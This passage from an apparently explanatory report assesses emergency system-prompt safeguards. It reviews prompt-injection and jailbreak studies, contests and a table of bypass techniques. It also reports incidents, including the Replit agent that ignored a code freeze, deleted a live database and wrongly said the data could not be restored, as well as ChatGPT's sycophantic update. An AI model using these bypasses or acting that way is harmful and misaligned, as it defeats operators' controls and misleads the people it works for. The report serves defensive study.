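The contrast was sharpest for Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist prompt injection. With Spotlighting, it resisted 99% of the fixed attacks but only 1% of the adaptive ones. For the first three models, neither prompt made much difference against the adaptive attacker.

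GPT-5 Mini resisted the attacks better. Spotlighting may have helped, since the attack success rate fell from 75% to 47%. But the search's results vary a lot between runs, and Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break this model too. GPT-5 Mini scored perfectly on a fixed test even without a defence, so that test could not have shown either the model's weakness or any benefit from spotlighting.

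The third prompt, RPO, is the closest to a safe-mode prompt because it is safety text meant to stop jailbreaks. Its developers used a program to find the wording that best resisted known attacks. On harmful requests from a public collection, the trained attacker still succeeded 98% of the time, and the attacker with access to the model's internals succeeded 96% of the time. The two sentences that the pharmacies' staff have an hour to write are unlikely to hold up better against attackers this strong.

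The human competitors produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching. The share of their submissions that succeeded was much lower than the share of tasks on which the automated search succeeded. For example, fewer than 1% of submissions against GPT-5 Mini succeeded, whether it had either prompt or neither. The success rate per submission was higher with Spotlighting than without it for four of six model settings and lower for the other two. This does not show that the prompt made those four weaker, because the comparison covered only one task and the competitors chose how much effort to spend on each version.

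The other nine defences also failed in most tests:

- Three relied on training. Adaptive attacks succeeded in 96% of tasks against Meta SecAlign, whose developers had reported 2% on fixed attacks, and in essentially every test against the other two.
- Four were filters that check text separately from the main model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main model, attacks got past three of them in at least 90% of tasks and past the fourth, PIGuard, in 71%.
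- Two relied on a check that the attacker was not supposed to know about. One failed in every case. The other, MELON, failed in 76% of tasks with Llama 3.3 when the attacker knew nothing about it and in 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

PIGuard looks like the strongest of these, but with it Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of ordinary tasks, down from 74%. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching left that share almost unchanged. Nasr and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank the defences, because the tasks, models and methods of attack differed between tests.

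Human attackers can succeed where the automated search fails. People and the search program both attacked the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the program succeeded on 69%. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded on 75%. Hundreds of people could try each combination, which gave them an advantage as a group, but the users of a public chatbot have the same advantage.

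### Competitions to break a rule

Public competitions show what happens when many people attack a rule that an operator has given a model. In an early one, at the 2024 SaTML conference on machine-learning security, teams hid a six-character secret in a system prompt and others tried to extract it. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports that 163 teams registered. Each defence could combine a system prompt with filters on the model's output. The organisers accepted 44 defences and rejected those that made the model less useful for other purposes.

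The attackers held 137,063 chats and extracted the secret in only 5,461 of them (4%), but they broke all 44 defences at least once. The winning teams had put fake secrets in their prompts as decoys, and successful attackers learned to recognise and ignore them. The models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are long obsolete, but in later competitions attackers also succeeded in a small share of attempts and still broke most of the defences.

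*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a much larger contest, held over a month in spring 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 scenarios, each with a policy that the agent was supposed to follow. In one, a shopping agent had information that its user was 14, so it should have refused to buy a gun. Of about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000, or about 3.4%, led to a violation. Every model broke its policies repeatedly, in every kind of scenario.

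The organisers then selected 4,700 of the strongest attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. The models violated their policies in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one attack per scenario, and most violated them in nearly all scenarios with ten. An attacker who starts from other people's successful attacks therefore needs far fewer attempts than one would expect from the 3.4% rate.

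*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest that focused on planted instructions and set a harder goal. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user a reply that concealed it. For example, an agent might mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In the contest, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main contest, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

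For each model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. But the attackers in the contest had more information than most real attackers would have. They could read the whole conversation that came before the planted text and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their measured success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

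These contests show that a written rule, even on a strong model, does not reliably hold when hundreds of people have a reason to break it. They don't measure how much harm the rules prevented, because none of them ran the same models without the rules.

### Pressure over many turns

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) tested whether a model gives way gradually when a user keeps pushing in the same conversation. An attacking model could send up to ten messages, each written in response to the previous refusals. It had one conversation with each of three targets, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, for each of five harmful goals, such as a fake academic abstract or a phishing email. The same three models served as judges, and an answer counted as a jailbreak if at least two of them rated it as detailed or full compliance.

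Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak. In three of them, the model complied with the first message. In the fourth, GPT-5.2 refused a request, then complied when the attacker gave a more respectable reason for it. In the remaining conversations, the models' refusals generally became firmer. This fits Wolf and colleagues' theoretical point that a refusal becomes part of the text and makes further refusals more likely.

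Fifteen conversations are far too few to estimate a general rate, as Owiredu-Ashley acknowledges. The attacking model was also unreliable. It had been trained on single messages instead of conversations, and it sometimes refused to attack. In trial runs of up to 30 turns, it gradually drifted from its goal and began thanking the target for its insights. The firm refusals may therefore be partly due to the weak attacker. By contrast, VentureBeat reports that attacks by the testing firm Promptfoo succeeded against GPT-5.2 78.5% of the time in conversations with several turns, up from 4.3% at baseline.

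In a much larger test, successes also came early. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used automated attackers with 7,826 harmful requests against three Anthropic models, and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. The strongest method explored several versions of a request at once and refined the most promising ones for up to three steps. It succeeded with 8.5% of the requests against Claude Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1. Against each of the Fable models, just over half of its successes came at the first step.

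Later attempts can still be useful even when successes come early. The easiest requests get answered first, which leaves the harder ones for later steps, as in the example with two kinds of request. A user who is firmly refused can also start a new conversation, where the earlier refusals no longer count against them.

Franco's results also show how much a fixed test can miss on current models. Fixed disguises, such as encoding a request or splitting it up, succeeded in at most 0.2% of about 47,000 attempts against each of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Comparing these rates with the adaptive method's slightly overstates the adaptive method's advantage, because one adaptive attempt could include many messages. The tests did not include an operator's system prompt or filters, and Franco expects that adding them would lower the rates.

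Newer models were not always safer. When the attacker presented a request more persuasively but received no feedback, attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 7.6% of the time against its successor, Fable 5.1. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the difference. Still, operators should retest a safe-mode prompt after upgrading the model.

### What the bypasses exploit

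Most known bypasses exploit one of seven weaknesses, and attackers often combine several. The measured results come from different tests, so they do not show which kind of bypass is the most dangerous.

| Weakness | How the bypass works | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed authority | The input imitates a source that ranks above the user, such as the operator. | In the 2025 agent contest, fake system instructions worked against every model. |
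| Reframed purpose | The attacker presents a forbidden request as legitimate work, such as research or fiction. | One persuasive message succeeded with 0.4% to 7.6% of requests in Franco's tests, depending on the model. |
| A request split into parts | No single part looks harmful, so the model has to infer the aim. | In Fu and colleagues' long-text tests, GPT-4.1 carried out 80% of such requests without a safety prompt and 24% with one. |
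| Long conversations | Earlier turns build up to the request or draw attention away from the rule. | In the SaTML contest, 15% of successful chats had four or more attacker messages, compared with 6% of failed ones. |
| Unusual encodings or languages | The request takes a form that the model has had less practice in refusing. | Fixed disguises, including encodings, succeeded in at most 0.2% of Franco's attempts. |
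| Planted content | Instructions arrive in a document, web page or tool result. | In the 2025 agent contest, these attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct ones. |
| Uncovered product routes | The request reaches the model through a service that does not add the prompt. | The prompt has no effect, so no success rate applies. |

A safe-mode prompt can address some of these weaknesses. It can state that claims of authority do not change the rule, and McCauley and colleagues' tests of the instruction hierarchy suggest that this helps. It can also ask the model to consider the combined effect of separate pieces, as in Fu and colleagues' experiment. But each addition addresses a kind of attack that the prompt's writer has already thought of. The low rate for encodings may not hold for other languages, which Franco did not test, or for less protected models.

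However well a prompt is worded, it has no effect on a route that never receives it. In its assessment of the Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, Anthropic says that updates to the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat service, largely dealt with some issues, including child safety. Such updates do not apply to its API, and Anthropic says it is working to address the issues in training for future models. If the pharmacies run the same chatbot on their website, in a phone app and on a telephone line, staff who change only the website's prompt leave the app and the telephone line unprotected. Checking every route is one of the few precautions that do not depend on how well the model follows instructions.

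### How persistent an attacker has to be

Most people who get a refusal will not run an automated search or spend a month trying to get around it. If the pharmacies' hostile users are a few bored customers who give up after five attempts, and each attempt has a 1% chance of working, each customer has only about a 5% chance of success. Against these customers, a safe-mode prompt works nearly as well as it does in a fixed test, and the 95% success rates of Nasr and colleagues' attackers are a poor guide to how often they will succeed.

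Experts also now need longer to jailbreak the best-protected models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, looks for *universal jailbreaks*, techniques that work across a wide range of forbidden requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute found them in every system it tested, but for biological misuse this took 40 times as long with one model as with another released six months earlier. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, an AISI researcher says the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours for some models (Davies, 2025).

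Testers have jailbroken later models about as quickly. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the US think tank CNAS, reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. For Claude Fable 5, AISI developed a jailbreak for single messages within hours and extended it to agents within days, though CNAS does not describe this one as universal. Those models had trained refusals and, in at least some cases, separate classifiers, so these times are weak evidence of how long a system prompt would resist attack by itself.

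Protection also varies with the type of harm. In the same talk, Davies said that getting around the safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful content, because companies had invested in protecting against the gravest risks. A developer is unlikely to have spent months defending against bad advice on painkillers, so the pharmacies should assume that someone who wants to get around their ban would need minutes rather than hours.

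Some bypasses don't take expertise. In July 2026, researchers at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, and had a program combine them at random (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). They called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one cost an average of about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

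When an experienced tester chose 500 combinations instead, 385 were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini. None of the 1,500 was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But Timm and colleagues deliberately left out adaptive attacks, and AISI's experts had already found a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours. Anthropic may have strengthened the model between the two tests. Even so, finding no universal jailbreak among 1,500 fixed combinations doesn't rule out a weakness that experts could find within hours.

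Relying on attackers' impatience is also risky because one patient attacker can find an attack that others then copy. In the 2026 agent contest, a single participant wrote a template that, with minimal changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against some models rose sharply at about the time participants discovered such templates.

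If 100 hostile users each try five times to get around the pharmacies' ban, with a 1% chance per attempt, about five will succeed. But if one of them posts wording that works half the time, and the others copy it and still try five times each, about 97% of them will succeed. Half is roughly the lowest rate at which successful attacks worked again on the same Claude and GPT models in the contest's reruns.

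CNAS uses four measures of a jailbreak's severity: how many kinds of request it works on, whether it works in long conversations and with agents, how dangerous the resulting material is, and *diffusion*, the number of people who can obtain or reproduce it. A prompt that anyone can paste is worse on diffusion than a method that only a specialist team can use.

Developers can train later models against public attacks, but this takes time and misses some attacks. The security firm 0DIN reports 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5 in *One jailbreak made headlines*. The firm promotes its own testing tool, and the Fable 5 figure is a minimum because 0DIN lost access to the model before it had finished testing.

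An operator can respond to a published bypass much faster, by rewording its safe-mode prompt within minutes. The new wording may block the exact text that was published, but it is less likely to stop the next variation, since Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with a prompt defence and those that worked without one. When their automated search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically needed 13 queries with no defence and 14 with either Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching.

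## What happened in real incidents

The clearest public case of a prompt used as an emergency control came in April 2025 and involved no attacker. OpenAI had released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and it changed the system prompt while preparing to withdraw the update. In other incidents, the prompt itself caused some of xAI's worst failures, and a coding agent at Replit deleted a customer's data despite repeated instructions to change nothing.

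### A flattering update to ChatGPT

The update changed GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. This worried the company because many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April, finished it on Friday, and spent the next two days watching how people used the new version. By Sunday it was clear that the model's behaviour was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt "to mitigate much of the negative impact quickly". On Monday it started a full rollback to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

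The new prompt was therefore the main protection for one to two days, while the rollback gradually took over. The prompt came too late for anyone who had used the update between Friday and Sunday night, so even a perfect one could have prevented at most about half of the exposure. Most of the delay was the time OpenAI took to recognise the problem. Some of its expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to its automated tests and to favourable reactions from a small group of users.

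OpenAI published neither prompt, but users extracted both. Willison (2025) compared them and found that the old one told the model to adapt to the user's tone and "match the user's vibe". The replacement told it to be warm but honest, and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

OpenAI later said that the flattery came from training, not from the old line in the system prompt. It had combined several training changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed that together they had weakened the reward signal that kept flattery in check. The old line had looked like the cause at first, and an OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, seemed to confirm this when he wrote that the original system message had had unintended effects. But other observers reported that the line had been in the prompt since long before the update.

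A prompt change can apparently reduce a fault that has another cause, so an improvement after the change is poor evidence that the old prompt was to blame. If the pharmacies' chatbot stopped recommending dangerous doses after staff rewrote its prompt, they would still need to check the supplier's update and the medicines database.

OpenAI does not report how much the new prompt helped. It wrote of mitigating much of the impact, but that was the purpose of the change and may not be a measured result. The company probably had no ready way to measure the effect, since its pre-release tests did not include one for flattery. It also removed the old line and added the new ones at the same time, so even if the model clearly improved, no one could tell which edit was responsible.

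The conditions suited a system prompt unusually well because OpenAI ran the product, the unwanted behaviour was easy to describe in a sentence, and few users had any reason to bypass the prompt to get more flattery. OpenAI still treated the prompt as a stopgap and began the rollback the next day.

### Grok's faulty instructions

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Users of X, the social network Musk also owns, can tag Grok in a public thread, and it replies there. In 2025, changes to its system prompt repeatedly caused harmful output.

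On 14 May, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt early that morning, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that the false claims continued for several hours. When users pointed out that an answer was off topic, Grok would apologise and then bring up the supposed genocide again.

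xAI restored the earlier prompt, and by the next day Grok seemed to be working normally. But on that same day it also cast doubt on the accepted number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. xAI attributed this to the unauthorised change as well, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*. The Decoder suggests a possible link, that the altered prompt had told Grok to distrust "mainstream narratives" in general. The evidence for that wording comes partly from Grok's own description of its prompt, which may be wrong. If it is right, an instruction aimed at one subject had changed the model's answers on another, and a test limited to South Africa would have missed the damage.

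Whoever made the change bypassed xAI's review process. The company promised to tighten its checks, set up a 24-hour monitoring team, and publish its system prompts. Publishing prompts is a limited safeguard because the prompt is only one influence on a model. In an earlier incident, in February, Grok had an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The Decoder reports that Grok's answers on the subject stayed softer even after xAI removed the instruction.

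The July incident was worse. Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes without provocation. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a code update had added a set of old instructions. xAI then ran *ablations*, tests that remove or change one part at a time, to find the lines responsible. One line told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who were politically correct. Others told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, to reply like a human and to be engaging.

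When Grok replies in a thread, its input includes other people's earlier posts, and these lines gave those posts more influence on its answers. xAI found that the faulty lines led Grok to reinforce whatever leanings users had already brought out, including hate speech, and to put consistency with earlier posts ahead of refusing. In the worked example of adversarial sentences, this would be like raising the factor by which each hostile sentence multiplies the odds of harm.

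xAI did not try to contain the problem with another prompt. It disabled the chatbot 16 hours after the update went live, then looked for the faulty lines, removed the old code and published the new prompt. This was a sensible order, since the instructions were themselves under suspicion.

xAI had also changed Grok's published prompt a few days earlier. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend the company told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) traces the edits that followed.

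| July 2025 | Change |
|---|---|
| 4–6 | xAI tells Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated. |
| 7 | A code update at about 11 pm Pacific time adds the old instructions. |
| 8 | Grok posts extremist replies, and xAI disables it. |
| 9 | xAI deletes the line about politically incorrect claims. |
| 12 | xAI adds a similar line, again on condition that the claims are well substantiated. |
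| 15 | xAI deletes a line about humour and vulgarity, and tells Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. |

Two possible causes therefore overlapped. xAI blamed the old instructions, but it also deleted the newer line the day after the incident. Czopek thinks Grok's training and the material it gathers probably contributed too. xAI's ablations are the most direct evidence, but the company named the faulty lines and gave no figures for how much each contributed.

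In the same week, xAI used a prompt as OpenAI had, to correct the behaviour of its new model, Grok 4. The model sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question, although its prompt did not tell it to. When asked for its surname, it searched the web, found jokes about the previous week's scandal and called itself MechaHitler. xAI told users that it had "tweaked the prompts" (Willison, 2025). It added a line telling Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and later extended that line to cover cases where a user asks Grok to search. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), xAI described consulting Musk's views as a fault that it was also working to fix in the underlying model.

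So the same company used a system prompt to contain a fault in one model within days of a prompt causing a fault in another. An operator can install a harmful instruction as quickly as a protective one, and a tired employee writing a safe-mode prompt may add a line with unexpected effects. A second reviewer reduces this risk but takes time. The pharmacies could avoid much of the delay if they wrote, reviewed and tested a few restrictive prompts before any incident.

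### An agent that ignored a freeze

Replit sells a coding agent that builds software from plain-language instructions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was using it to build an app. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's live database, which according to SaaStr held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,190 of companies.

Lemkin had declared a *code freeze*, a period in which nobody may change the software. SaaStr says he had repeated the instruction many times, including eleven times in capital letters. No outsider was trying to manipulate the agent. When its database queries came back empty, it responded by running destructive commands.

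Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a public post, quoted by Fortune (2025), that the agent had deleted data from the live database, which he called "unacceptable". He also acknowledged the complaints about the freeze. SaaStr is the only source for the number of warnings. The widely repeated explanation that the agent "panicked" comes from the agent's reply when Lemkin asked what had happened. A model's explanation of its own actions may be plausible but wrong.

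The agent wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, and he later recovered the data himself. SaaStr calls this a lie, but it also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so the agent was more likely mistaken than lying. A customer who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data.

The case is only indirect evidence about safe-mode prompts, because Lemkin was a customer and his warnings presumably reached the agent as user messages. Replit's system prompt should carry more authority. But the outcome fits the instruction-hierarchy tests, in which models often broke a ban on all tools. They also failed more often as conversations grew longer, and Lemkin's project had taken more than 100 hours.

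The agent may well have respected the freeze many times before breaking it. That is little comfort when actions are irreversible, because even without an attacker, a small chance of disobeying adds up over many decisions. An agent with a 99% chance of obeying at each of 200 independent decisions has about an 87% chance of breaking the freeze at least once.

Replit's main remedy was to give new apps separate databases for development and live data, a protection that did not depend on persuading the agent. The app in the incident had used one database for both, and SaaStr says that nobody could have enforced a true freeze on such a system. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* explains that changes now go to the development database, and a developer has to move them to the live one by hand. Replit also improved its restore functions and announced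 a mode in which customers could plan with the agent without letting it touch the code. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

### A safeguard that testers evaded again

A small change of wording defeated an emergency safeguard at OpenAI in 2026. Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, found a way to make ChatGPT produce violent and sexualised images. The BBC's report, reprinted by Graphic Online as *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, leaves out the testers' wording.

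Mindgard told OpenAI about the problem in May 2026 and received an automated reply. Mindgard's researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the wording, but they easily got around the block. When the BBC contacted OpenAI in June, the company said it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt". With further small changes, the researchers again got the model to produce disturbing images.

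The "prompt" in that statement is the user's request, and OpenAI did not say what the safeguard was. It may have been a new system instruction, a filter, further training or a combination. The BBC understood that the company was also adding protections that would "encourage the model not to generate images" in response to the request. Either a system instruction or training would fit that description. OpenAI also mentioned automated systems and human reviewers that block harmful material. The episode is therefore evidence about quick fixes in general, not a documented failure of a safe-mode prompt.

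It was also the second such dispute in six months. According to Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026), the company discovered in January that ChatGPT could produce sexualised images of real people, and told OpenAI on 28 January. OpenAI later said it had fixed the problem, but Mindgard's researchers said another approach still worked and showed the BBC a new image made with it.

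Mindgard profits from finding such weaknesses, but the BBC saw some of the images, which is good evidence that the bypass worked. This doesn't show how often it worked, and the safeguard may still have stopped most people who merely copied the original wording. It failed against testers who revised their request after the fix, as Nasr and colleagues' attackers did.

A few refusals are equally weak evidence that a fix has succeeded. In July 2026, Mindgard reported a similar weakness in Grok. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that Grok refused every time Axios tried the wording. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts could eventually succeed, and shared a video of the method still working. Both accounts can be true if each attempt has only a small chance of success.

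### How often organisations restrict a system

These episodes are famous partly because they went badly. Popchanovska and colleagues looked more broadly, classifying the reported responses to incidents in three databases. Of the 6,893 records with a classified response, between 19.5% and 25.2% were classified as restricting, disabling or withdrawing a system, depending on the database. Investigations appeared in 30% to 43% of the records, and legal or regulatory action in 34% to 45%.

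These percentages exclude about 2,800 of the researchers' original 9,705 records, in which a language model found no reported response or no actual AI incident. If none of the excluded records involved a restriction, the share falls to roughly 14% to 18% of all records.

The category covers very different actions. After Italy's data protection authority intervened in 2023, OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country by blocking access, then restored access after correcting several of the violations. In another record, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would help users think through personal problems instead of answering directly. This is closer to what a safe-mode prompt does, although the record does not establish how OpenAI made the change. None of the taxonomy's 32 subcategories is specific to system prompts, so nobody can use it to count how often operators change those prompts.

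The figures are also approximate, because a language model assigned the categories and sometimes got them wrong. The parent company of the news site CNET paused its AI-written articles after readers found errors, but neither record of that incident has the restriction label. A record about ChatGPT falsely claiming that a Norwegian man had killed his children has the label because the article also mentions that Apple had suspended an unrelated tool. Two human annotators who read the same 300 records also disagreed, with one finding a restriction of a system or its features in 39 and the other in 56.

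Popchanovska and colleagues did not check whether organisations carried out the reported responses or whether those responses worked. Their results support the claim that organisations often choose restrictions, but do not show which restrictions prevent the most harm.

### Measuring what a prompt change did

Incident reports are good evidence of how quickly events happened and in what order. OpenAI's account shows that a large company could change a prompt hours before it could start a rollback, and xAI's account shows that a bad instruction could stay live for 16 hours. Reports also reveal kinds of failure that a laboratory test might not include, such as a chatbot finding and repeating jokes about its own scandal.

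Real incidents rarely show what would have happened without the prompt. If complaints about ChatGPT fell on the Monday after the change, the new prompt may have worked, but the rollback had also begun, and some annoyed users may have stopped complaining or left. To separate these effects, OpenAI would have needed to compare answers to the same questions with and without the new prompt. Neumann and colleagues note that developers rarely report systematic tests of how well their system prompts work.

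New York Times reporters tested how changes to Grok's system prompt affected its political answers. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, they asked Grok 41 political questions from a research organisation under the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. By 11 July 2025, the updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Its answers on social issues such as abortion still leaned left. A version sold to businesses without these instructions gave more neutral answers.

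The prompt therefore had a strong but uneven effect, and the model's training apparently still dominated on some subjects. The reporters tested political leaning, not safety, and asked their questions directly rather than in threads full of hostile posts. But the same method would work for testing a safe-mode prompt. Even after an incident, the pharmacies could run their list of medicine questions with the old prompt and the new one, without any customer seeing the dangerous answers. If the supplier had replaced the model in the meantime, though, the staff could not recreate the original fault.

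Another method is to sample the live service's output. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) did this from outside the company in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, after Grok's new image-editing feature had produced a large number of sexualised pictures of real people. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026, they collected about two million public conversations with Grok and analysed 50,041 in which it had made an image. They estimated that about 3% of these contained a sexualised image of a real person made without consent, and such images kept appearing throughout the period.

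This rate has a known denominator, which a collection of news stories lacks. It still can't show what any restriction achieved, because the sampling began after the scandal, leaving no earlier baseline. The researchers may also have missed some of the worst images, since they could no longer retrieve the pictures from 1,436 conversations, possibly because users or X had deleted them.

A sample of this size would have been large enough to show whether an emergency change worked. It averaged about 1,350 image conversations a day, of which about 40 were harmful. If a new prompt had halved the harmful conversations to about 20 a day, the drop would have been distinguishable from chance variation within a few days. An operator can see all of its own traffic, so it could measure the change sooner if it had started counting before it switched the prompt on.

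News reports also tend to miss successes, because a prompt that stops a chatbot from giving dangerous advice before many customers notice leaves little to report. Suppose operators install 100 safe-mode prompts in a year and 90 of them work. If journalists report five of the ten failures but only three of the 90 successes, five of the eight published cases (about 63%) will be failures, when the true failure rate is 10%. These figures are only an illustration, since the real proportions are unknown.

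## Filters and classifiers outside the model

OpenAI contained ChatGPT's flattery with a new instruction, and xAI contained Grok's hate speech by switching the chatbot off. A filter, such as Mistral's Custom Guardrails, is a third option. It keeps the service running and doesn't rely on the model to follow an instruction. If a user persuades the model to write a forbidden answer, the filter can still block it.

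The simplest filters search for words or patterns on a list. Others are classifiers, most of which are machine-learning models themselves, so they make mistakes and attackers can fool them.

### Where the checks sit

If a customer asks the pharmacies' chatbot how many painkillers they can take in a day, the operator can check the exchange at several points.

| Check | What it examines | Main limitation |
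|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The customer's message, before it reaches the model | An innocent question can still get a dangerous answer |
| Internal probe | The main model's internal state while it reads and writes | It requires access to the model's internals |
| Output filter | The reply, either complete or as the model writes it | A disguised reply can look harmless by itself |
| Exchange classifier | The reply together with the message that led to it | A large one is expensive to run on every exchange |
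| Tool-result screen | A web page, email or database entry, before it reaches an agent | It does not check what the agent does next |

Since this customer's question is harmless, the pharmacies need to check the reply. They could start with a crude rule that blocks any reply containing a number of tablets or milligrams and instead shows a message suggesting the customer ask a pharmacist. Staff could write the rule without knowing why the doses are wrong. But it would also block correct doses and miss dangerous ones phrased in unexpected ways.

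Some output filters check a reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway. This avoids a long wait, but the user may already have read the beginning. The block can also fail. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a test of Anthropic's classifiers, a software error let through up to 128 more words or word fragments after the classifier had flagged the output. Staff should therefore test what reaches the user as well as the classifier's scores.

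### Moving the threshold

Suppose the chatbot gives 10,000 answers a day, 40 of them dangerous, and that a classifier scores each answer from 0 to 1 and blocks those above the operator's threshold. With invented but plausible figures, three thresholds might give these results:

| Threshold | Dangerous answers blocked | Good answers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 of 40 | 10 of 9,960 |
| 0.5 | 32 of 40 | 100 of 9,960 |
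| 0.2 | 38 of 40 | 598 of 9,960 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 would stop six more dangerous answers but also block 498 more good ones. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's terms, this changes how readily the system refuses without improving its ability to tell good answers from dangerous ones.

Sharma and colleagues set limits on wrongful blocks, then chose the combination of thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. A company can accept more wrongful blocks where it considers the risk higher. Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5 a larger safety margin than its other models, so that model's classifiers presumably block more borderline requests.

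### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

To train their classifiers, Sharma and colleagues start with a *constitution*, a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The one for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry but forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then writes example requests and answers of each kind. The researchers create more examples by translating, paraphrasing and rewriting these in the style of known jailbreaks, and train the classifiers on the results. To cover a new harm, they can change the list and generate new examples without collecting real ones.

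The first prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody found a single method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype's settings were too strict for a real product, since it refused about 44% of traffic from Claude's public chat service.

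A later version, trained only on chemical weapons, was much more practical. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post about the same research, reports that the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts fell from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, an increase small enough to be chance, and computing costs rose by 23.7%.

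Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system for a week. The 339 people who got past at least one of the challenge's eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants had by the end, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout. In a live service, it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and fixed the weaknesses those users found.

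Further testing showed that attackers could exploit the separation between the input and output classifiers. They scattered a harmful request among harmless material, or had the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only when read with the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier that reads the question and answer together. To save money, they put a smaller classifier in front of it, so that only suspicious exchanges reached the larger one.

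In the final system, an internal probe does the first check. It takes the numbers that make up the model's internal state, *h*, and calculates a probability of harm:

*p* = *σ*(*w* · *h* + *b*)

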